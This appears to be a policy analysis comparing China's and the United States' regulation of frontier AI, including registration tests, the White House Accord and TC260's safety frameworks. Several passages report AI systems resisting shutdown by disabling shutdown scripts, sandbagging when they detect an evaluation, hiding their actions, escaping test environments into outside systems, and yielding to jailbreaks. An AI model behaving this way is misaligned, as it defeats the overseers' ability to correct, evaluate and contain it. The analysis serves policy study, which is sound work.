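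The written framework has clarified little. The administration finished it in early August, reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI companies were unhappy about not being informed about it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

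China is more open than the United States about how it tests models. The CAC keeps each company's scores private, but anyone can read the standard that models have to meet. The American benchmark is classified, and the public can't read the framework around it.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign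 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

These promises come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order, because they concern what a model does without instructions. They are also voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) used the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the deal.

A White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical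 controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The deadlines are for preparation. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline and then release a new model before an auditor had reached a conclusion about it.

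### The two countries compared

Prabhakar and colleagues warn against comparing countries by their best-known documents, because companies must obey a law but may ignore even very thorough guidance on the same subject. The table therefore separates American state laws from federal measures.

| | China: generative AI registration | US states: SB 53 and RAISE Act | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
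| Legal force | Binding rules, backed by a recommended technical standard | Binding statutes; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary testing and Accord; binding export controls |
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion | A very large training run, with more duties for high-revenue developers | Cyber ability for the testing order; a national security concern for export controls |
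| What the tests cover | Political content, discrimination, commercial harms and individual rights | Catastrophic risks | Cyber ability; under the Accord, unintended behavior |
| Who tests | The company, then officials | The developer, with outside evaluators if it chooses | Federal agencies; auditors hired by the companies |
| Internal use | Exempt | Developers must assess the risks and report to the state | Only as far as developers agree |
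| Power to block a release | Yes, for public services | No | No formal licensing power, but export controls had that effect in June 2026 |
| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders and suspension of service; fines under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None for leaving the voluntary schemes; civil and criminal penalties under export law |
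| Models held back because of capabilities | Sheehan's reported delays arose from content-focused testing | No power to hold one back | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 at the government's request |

China requires more of ordinary public AI services than the United States does. If Qinghe's model were small and had no unusual hacking ability, neither the American state laws nor the June order would apply to it, but in China it would need a full review because the public could use it.

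The answer changes if Qinghe becomes a frontier developer and trains a far more powerful model for its own engineers. China's registration rules would not apply until Qinghe offered a service to the public. In California, SB 53 would require it to assess the catastrophic risks of using the model internally and report them to the state, although the law would not let officials order it to stop. California's rule is therefore stricter on paper for dangers that arise before release, which is when many people expect loss of control to begin.

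Both governments have shown that they can keep a powerful model from the public when a company decides to release it. The CAC can do so through a standing procedure that it applies to every new public chatbot. The US government has intervened in only a few launches, but it did so because of what the models might help an attacker do.

The clearest known case of a government stopping a frontier model because of its capabilities may therefore be American. This is uncertain because the CAC does not publish its refusals, and Chinese officials could have told a developer to hold back a model with dangerous abilities without outsiders knowing.

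### How much the American interventions prove

Critics call the American measures improvised. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to the business news site PYMNTS. He thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had earlier dismissed the risks and so had not prepared for them or hired the necessary experts. The measures are also easy to reverse. The export ban lasted less than three weeks, a company can leave the Accord without penalty, and the next president could drop the whole approach.

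The criticism is fair, though part of it also applies to China, where officials began testing chatbots without an explicit legal basis and learned as they went. The larger difference is that Chinese regulators have repeated their process many times. They have completed more than a thousand full registrations, so companies can plan for the process and observers can expect it to continue. The American interventions of June and July were a handful of decisions, too few to show what officials would do about the next dangerous model.

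The purpose of the export ban also limits what the ban proves about US restraint. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Washington had increased its scrutiny of new models partly because it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them. By its terms the ban applied only to foreigners, and the government reopened Mythos 5 to trusted American organizations first. A government that wanted to win an AI race could take the same steps. The ban shows that Washington would hold back a release, which counts as capability restraint. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would accept slower progress, because the directive, as Anthropic described it, put no limit on training the next model.

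Still, the episode shows that a government's rules can be a poor guide to its behavior. In May 2026 the United States had no federal licensing of AI models, and its president had just refused to sign even a voluntary testing order because he feared losing ground to China. Within a month his administration had forced the country's most advanced models off the market, which no one could have predicted from the American rules alone. Beijing could surprise observers in the same way, so the absence of a published Chinese rule against dangerous capabilities is only modest evidence that Beijing would allow a dangerous model.

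## Do the pre-release tests look for dangerous capabilities?

The published tests do not look for dangerous capabilities. They measure how often a chatbot gives an illegal, offensive or useless answer, not whether the model could break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Officials also question each chatbot themselves before they register it. They keep those questions secret, so they could be looking for dangerous capabilities. Bit Wise could establish only that the official tests "may or may not mimic" the published ones.

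People who reject the argument from regulation base most of their case on this gap. If officials dislike a model's answer, the company changes that answer, and the model keeps its other abilities. Beijing could therefore enforce the rules strictly for years, at real cost to its companies, without ever holding back a model because of its capabilities.

### What the 31 risks cover

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard companies follow when preparing for registration, groups its 31 risks under five headings. The headings don't show the harms clearly. "Socialist core values", for instance, covers pornography as well as subversion, so this table sorts the risks by kind of harm.

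| Kind of harm | Risks in the standard | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to stability; false and harmful information; anything else the law forbids | 5 |
| Social harms | Promotion of terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; nine kinds of discrimination; danger to someone's physical or mental health | 13 |
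| Commercial and privacy harms | Five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement; six violations of personal rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy | 11 |
| Poor answers in sensitive uses | Inaccurate answers; useless answers | 2 |
| Dangerous capabilities | None | 0 |

A few of these risks could go in more than one row. False information, for example, might be a rumor about a vaccine or an unwelcome account of a protest.

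Officials could also stretch some entries to cover weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent surely endanger national security, and the law forbids them anyway, so a chatbot that printed them could fail. But a model that was able to produce the same instructions and refused would pass, and anyone who found a way around the refusal could still get them.

The test questions are also weighted toward politics and discrimination. A company must write at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under those two headings, but only 20 for each of the other 14. The separate bank of questions that the model should refuse has to cover only those 17 risks. Qinghe, the imaginary start-up, could meet all these minimums without asking its chatbot to write malware.

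### The sentence that disappeared

An earlier version of the standard did mention dangerous capabilities. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told companies to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The same sentence told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

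The document included no test for this sentence. It required companies to assess themselves against every provision in chapters 5 to 8, but the sentence was in chapter 4, so a company could have ignored it and still accurately reported that it fully met the requirements.

Bit Wise noticed that the sentence was missing from the May 2024 draft of the national standard, and the final text from the Standardization Administration of China did not restore it. The drafters have not explained why. The sentence was a warning with no test attached, and they may have thought it too vague to include among measurable requirements. Or they may have planned to cover the subject elsewhere, since non-binding guidance issued in September 2024 discusses loss of control. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that officials had stopped worrying about loss of control.

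GB/T 45654-2025 does not make registration depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, and ignorance probably doesn't explain this gap either. Chinese institutions with state backing can evidently write such tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped draft the 2024 text, and its researchers now run them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses models for cyber offense, deception and uncontrolled AI research and development, among other risks. In the same month, a think tank under the industry ministry added "frontier safety" to its benchmark. The new part covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

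Other binding rules have done little to require testing for dangerous capabilities. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new legal requirements. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to the labeling of AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

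### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials call what the standard protects *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security" and is the second half of the Chinese term for national security. The Georgetown University translators usually chose "safety" because they thought the text mainly concerned accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title.

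Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that this ambiguity misleads foreigners. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville notes that ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the new registration standards, which in his view put the Party's political security first.

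Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions that its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. A body central to drafting the standard had helped write the questions, which class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as possible extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and DeepSeek named none and described the government's good work. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised the government.

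Colville's evidence shows that a Chinese company can promise *anquan* without promising to test for catastrophic risks, but not that the word has only a political meaning. The industry ministry's think tank uses it for a benchmark that includes loss of control, and Colville accepts that Chinese companies have internal safety tests of their own. The tests attached to a promise of *anquan* are a better guide to what the promise means than the word itself.

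### What a 90% pass mark allows

Qinghe's model can pass the main test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That is a reasonable standard for much of the list, since a stereotype about people from another province does limited harm.

Now suppose that Qinghe voluntarily tests whether its model will help with weapons. It writes 20 questions, the minimum for a risk outside politics and discrimination, and adds them to a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. The model could give usable answers to all ten and still pass with up to 90 other failures, because the mark is an average over the whole list and good answers about copyright offset dangerous ones about weapons.

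The refusal test is stricter, but a model can still pass if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse (5%). If each attempt to get a forbidden answer independently had a 5% chance of working, someone who tried 50 times would have a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can learn from their failures. One success may be enough to give a user the missing step in making a pathogen, which is much more dangerous than an insult to a national hero.

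Even if a model refuses all 300 questions in a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. An attacker can easily ask more than a hundred times, and can choose questions the company never thought of.

This weakness also exists outside China. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts can get past developers' safeguards about half the time. The difference is that China's pass marks make a substantial failure rate officially acceptable.

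People who test for dangerous capabilities count differently. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of the ten attempts.

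Nine harmless results out of ten would meet a 90% pass mark, but the two institutes concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier than a real attack on a well-run company.

### Models the rules never reach

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

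Qinghe could therefore train a model of any size and use thousands of copies to write the company's own software without generative AI registration. It also wouldn't need to register if it sold access only to customers in Singapore, or even in Hong Kong, which Chinese rules of this kind treat as outside the mainland.

The standard doesn't obviously cover a file of weights posted on a public website. It defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through interfaces such as a chat window or a connection for other software. A company that builds a public app in China on the downloaded model still has to go through the CAC, but someone who runs a copy privately or serves only users abroad does not.

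Some effects of content control persist when a model runs outside the company's own service, because companies have to build acceptable answers into the model itself to reach the 90% mark. Colville used DeepSeek's model through an outside provider and still got the official line on Uyghur culture. But the keyword filters and monitoring staff cover only the company's own service, and a user with technical skill can remove the trained refusals from the weights.

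Beijing has so far accepted this. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in openly distributing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If they misjudge a later model, they will be unable to correct the mistake. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that an open model that passes a badly set threshold will spread worldwide, and anyone can then adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

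The exemption for research and internal use is the most important part of the rules for loss of control. After training a model, a developer usually gives it access to code and computers, to find out what it can do and to put it to work, before offering it to the public. Suppose Qinghe's model copied itself to outside servers while the company's engineers were using it. Officials would not receive a test account until Qinghe applied for registration, after the model had already escaped.

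The standard requires companies to train models on separate computers from those that serve users, but the stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access. It doesn't say how to contain a model that tries to escape. Chinese models pose this danger as well as American ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped from a test environment at UK AISI in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

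### How leading Chinese models do on independent tests

If China's content rules also protected against serious misuse, the country's leading models should do well when outsiders test their safeguards. The results are mixed, and most of the detailed ones come from CAISI, which is part of NIST in the US Commerce Department and has an interest in the outcome. When CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST that "American AI dominates".

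A Just Security commentary counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. It calls the models' safeguards consistently weak and mentions a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Its author wants Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers, so this summary is not neutral either.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as sabotage, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

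CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, working step by step for up to 300 turns. CAISI did not state a malicious purpose in these tasks, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese models.

The comparison with American models is not quite fair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai applies to its own service. The results therefore apply mainly to the copies that anyone can download, and much less to a registered chatbot in China. Even for those copies, the results are a minimum, because CAISI did not try to remove the model's refusals.

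Kimi K3 did no better on safeguards a month later. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. It was also more capable than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

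These scores suggest that Chinese officials have had less reason to test for dangerous capabilities because Chinese models have been less dangerous than American ones, but that excuse is getting weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute had earlier estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. At that distance, by about the end of 2026 China's best models should have the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed Washington in April.

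Chinese testers have found some of the same problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad, so its finding makes CAISI's results harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

American safeguards aren't secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. But the case against the Chinese rules depends only on the fact that a leading Chinese company can satisfy the regulator at home while publishing a model that will help build a cyberattack, not on whether American companies have good safeguards.

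### How far the tools of censorship carry over

Defenders of the rules reply that companies use the same methods to keep a chatbot from contradicting the Party as to keep it from helping a terrorist. In both cases, a company filters the training data, trains the model to refuse, tests it with awkward questions and monitors what users type. Chinese developers have had to practice these methods since 2023, and officials have had to learn how to check the work.

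Filtering training data, as China does for censorship, would work best against dangerous capabilities that depend on specialist knowledge. Bit Wise explains that Chinese analysts call their approach "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model should not produce forbidden material if that material never enters its training data. A filter that removes banned slogans could also remove laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), non-binding Chinese guidance from 2025 proposes keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training.

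Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offense in its Kimi models, a step the registration standard had not required.

Spot checks are also poor at finding rare material. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that an attacker may be able to tamper with a model by inserting as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data. If Qinghe trained on 100 million documents and checked the required 4,000 by hand, it would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. But the standard also requires a separate check of the finished model for backdoors, which addresses the problem more directly.

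Refusal training carries over less well from political topics to cybersecurity. A model can learn to avoid political questions because their topic usually identifies them, but the same exploit can serve a defender testing a system or a thief breaking into it. The results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation because the model refused requests that stated a bad purpose but accepted the technical work when no bad purpose was mentioned.

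**Red-teaming** means trying to make a model misbehave. Colville uses the term for the standard's question banks, but Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, points out that the tests are simple questions and answers. Testers don't have to trick the model or keep pressing after it refuses. A company that passes the registration tests may therefore have little practice against a determined attacker, though a separate Chinese standard on machine learning covers hostile attacks on models and may apply in part.

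**Monitoring** helps against both kinds of misuse when the company runs the service, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy. According to Bit Wise, Chinese chatbots usually close a conversation after a refusal, which slows repeated attempts. The same system could suspend a user who keeps asking for malware.

Some of the wider duties are useful too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put no Chinese company in their top group of three but commended several safety practices that Chinese regulation makes compulsory. The binding requirements include incident reporting, which would help officials learn about dangerous failures as well as embarrassing ones.

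Content controls overlap little with the safeguards needed against loss of control. They work on the text that passes between a model and a user, but an agent that copies itself to another server is issuing commands to computers, and there may be no user. A model that could deceive its testers might give acceptable answers during registration and behave differently afterward, which a bank of questions would not reveal.

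*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This suggests that getting better at preventing misuse doesn't automatically make a model easier to control. The finding covers American as well as Chinese developers, so it can't be used to measure the effect of Chinese rules.

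Officials could add questions about weapons to the existing review fairly easily, since they already have test accounts and a procedure for sending a model back. Testing what an agent can do takes much more work. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for each of the ten attempts. Chinese regulators register dozens of services a month, so they would have to pick out the few models that need such a test, but the current rules include no measure of what a model can do.

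## Has Chinese policy turned to loss of control since 2024?

Chinese officials have warned about loss of control every year since 2024, in more detail each time, but have not yet turned these warnings into binding limits on model capabilities. They no longer care only about content, though nearly everything they require of companies still concerns it.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest record of the change. Under the CAC's direction, TC260, the committee that wrote the first registration standard, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

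### From a future scenario to reported incidents

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility. It wrote that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control (English text in SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024). In the committee's list of risks, reproduced by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" came last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

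A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 added that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent than expected and then begin to seek power. It also made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, though the drafters still paid a lot of attention to content.

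TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes incidents of unexpected autonomous behavior, in a box that draws on industry reports. Some models refused to stop when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue the task. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favorable result. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

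The drafters name no companies, but the break-in closely resembles an American case. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its evaluation environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

In Version 3.0, TC260 also moved deception and disobedience into the group of risks it treats as a model's inherent flaws, which includes invented facts. Developers may therefore have to deal with them now, as they do with other faults in their products. The committee adds that such behavior casts doubt on whether safety evaluations work, a doubt that also applies to China's own registration tests.

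In the preface, TC260 goes further and writes that AI has begun to optimize its own learning and improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human control. This passage seems to contradict Scott Alexander's claim that the Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement, at least for the experts who advise the CAC. It doesn't show that China's top leaders share the concern, but some of the Framework's language comes from them. In April 2025 Xi Jinping asked the Politburo for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Version 3.0 repeats this list, as well as Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control.

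Thorbecke thinks TC260 published an English text of version 3.0 with Western audiences in mind. That is plausible, but the committee had also issued version 1.0 in English, so the translation is weak evidence of why the warnings became stronger.

| Version | Loss of control | Main additions for managing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | A future possibility, listed under ethics | Proposals to test systems by level of risk and register some of them |
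| 2.0 (September 2025) | A possible sudden leap in intelligence; prevention becomes a principle | Grades of risk |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Reported cases of resisting shutdown, hiding abilities and breaking into systems | A risk management framework for agents |

### Innovation is still the first priority

Despite its warnings in version 3.0, TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority in the opening principles, and describes preventing risks as the "starting point" and goal of governance. It used the same formula in version 1.0, so two years of worsening news about AI agents did not change the official order of priorities.

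The principles include a commitment to take timely measures against risks to human survival, national security and the public interest. They also call for officials to be tolerant toward AI research and to give new technology room for mistakes, through supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes. On catastrophic risks, TC260 asks for active study of norms that everyone could agree on, but it proposes none itself.

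The list of risks also includes an item that would push China toward faster development. TC260 warns that certain countries are using export controls to cut off the global supply of AI chips, software and tools. An official could act on this warning by helping Chinese companies get more computing power. The Framework treats both dependence on foreign chips and loss of human control as safety risks, but reducing the first could make the second more likely.

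In Version 3.0, TC260 writes that users can remove, weaken or get around an open-weight model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. In Chinese Press' *AI Safety Governance Is Upgraded Again* (2026), a state television interviewer said that the new version sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Such red lines would apply to the people who use a model and would not necessarily stop a company from publishing one.

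### How the risk grades work

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, and version 3.0 keeps the approach. Officials and companies are supposed to choose safeguards based on where and how widely an AI system is used and how intelligent it is.

The grades could eventually become a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because they take intelligence into account. But intelligence is only one of three factors, alongside setting and scale. Suppose Qinghe, the imaginary start-up, has a modest chatbot that advises millions of hospital patients and a far more capable model that 40 engineers use to write software. The chatbot gets a high grade for its setting and scale. The engineers' model is more likely to escape human control, but it has a routine setting and few users, so its grade depends on how much weight an assessor gives to intelligence.

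A draft national standard on AI applications deals with part of this problem. China Briefing describes five risk levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on how likely and how severe a harm would be. The assessor considers the setting, the system's abilities and the kind of task, with separate categories for producing content, supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously. The strictest applicable criterion decides the overall level, so a small number of users should not offset a dangerous ability. But the standard is still a draft, and it grades applications, which a model that Qinghe is still training does not yet have.

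TC260 first proposed something closer to a capability threshold in 2024. Version 1.0 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", as well as those in specific industries. It gave no number, and the registration system still has no such threshold.

### Permissions for AI agents

The longest of version 3.0's three appendices is a risk management framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, considers the attention to agents the main difference from earlier versions. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explains that an agent's actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

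The body of the document sorts the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its goal or drift away from it while planning. The tools it calls may be faulty or malicious. Finally, its memory may contain false information or leak private data. Most of these are ordinary security problems. But in a later passage on cyberattacks, TC260 describes an agent that has a legitimate task, decides on its own that an attack would help, and carries it out. The committee says this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

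China had issued a separate policy on agents four months earlier. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry signed it, according to the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). According to the news site Forkast, the policy's central idea is that developers sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those the agent may make alone. Even for the last group, the user has a right to know what the agent is doing and keeps the final say.

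If Qinghe sold an office assistant, it might let the agent sort email by itself, require approval before the agent paid a bill, and have a person sign contracts. These limits would prevent many accidents, but they would do less against the behavior TC260 describes in its box, because an agent that disables its shutdown script is already breaking the limits its developer set. The May policy partly allows for this by calling on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and it lists "operational loss of control" as a risk.

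These provisions are less firm than news reports suggest when they call them requirements. The document is a set of "implementation opinions", a type of policy paper that guides officials and companies but ranks below departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. The newsletter Geopolitechs notes that much of it concerns decision boundaries, human oversight and keeping records of what agents do. The document also calls for stricter filing, testing and certification of agents in finance, health care, government and the courts. That list covers sensitive settings but would leave out a very capable agent inside an AI company.

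In June 2026 Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, published a more technical guide with a research institute under the industry ministry. It rates assistant agents from L1 to L5 and recommends, among other things, isolating agents in sandboxes, having people review dangerous operations and monitoring how groups of agents behave. The ratings measure how well a product is protected, so a harmless assistant with excellent security could reach L5. The guide also asks for ideological review in government uses and recommends a base of trusted knowledge, which Xinhua supplies, so content safety rules are evidently being extended from chatbots to agents.

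### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has far more legal weight than any of this guidance. Its new AI clause mentions risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, but it describes what the state will support and strengthen. It gives developers no new duty, as Concordia AI also concluded. The law already required network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. That duty could apply if Qinghe's agent broke into a bank, but if the agent only hid its abilities during an internal test, there might be no incident to report.

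The clause does give regulators a basis in national law for later rules on AI risk.

A comprehensive AI law could create the missing duties. In its annual plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft among the bills it was preparing for the legislature, but in the 2025 plan it dropped the named bill and referred more vaguely to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

Officials returned to the subject in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, the Straits Times reports. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These statements are more encouraging than the 2025 plan, but the word "research" suggests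 that officials are still deciding what the law should contain. The promise of faster legislation also leaves open whether the law would limit capabilities or just consolidate the existing rules on content, data and consumers.

### Planning for an AI emergency

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as matters for monitoring and prevention. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse.

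That inference may be too strong, because the plan also lists network data security, and an official could have added AI security with leaks and service failures in mind. The plan is better evidence that the state expects to respond to AI incidents than that it expects a model to escape.

In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide that applies the general idea to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with models, and it recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

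Such a guide would help if Qinghe's public chatbot began giving thousands of people instructions for an attack. The company could detect the pattern by monitoring inputs and outputs, then suspend the service. But recovery may be impossible if a model has copied itself to servers abroad or if anyone can download its weights. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish emergency response from prevention, comparing them to fire escapes and fire-resistant building codes. They want both, and they find China's measures for prevention during research and development underdeveloped.

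### What developers have promised

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to adopt **frontier safety policies**. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, says how it will test for them and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, so it has already decided how to respond when the tests give an early warning.

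In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which gives China a detailed model for managing frontier AI risks. It is separate from TC260's document, despite the similar name. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Under the framework, developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterward. They add protection and oversight if the model approaches a yellow line, and may have to restrict further development or release if it crosses a red line.

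This comes much closer to restraining capabilities than anything in the registration standard. But the laboratory and Concordia AI offer their framework as an example for other developers, who are free to ignore it.

Companies have made broader promises in an updated version of the December 2024 safety pledge, which five more companies signed in July 2025. It calls for assessing the risk of abuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but that is a generous reading of a vague phrase. Neither version of the pledge specifies which test result should make a company stop.

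DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, but it didn't publish the results. Thorbecke notes that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy". DeepSeek therefore seems to take the danger seriously, but outsiders can't tell what test result would lead it to hold back a model.

### The instruments ranked by legal force

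The table runs from the instruments with the most legal force to those with the least.

| Instrument | Legal force | Capability threshold | Duty to report | Power to stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | National law | None | Cybersecurity incidents in general; nothing added for AI | The AI clause adds none |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Departmental rules | None | Illegal content | Can stop a public service, but not training |
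| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Directs officials | None | No AI-specific duty for developers | No AI-specific power |
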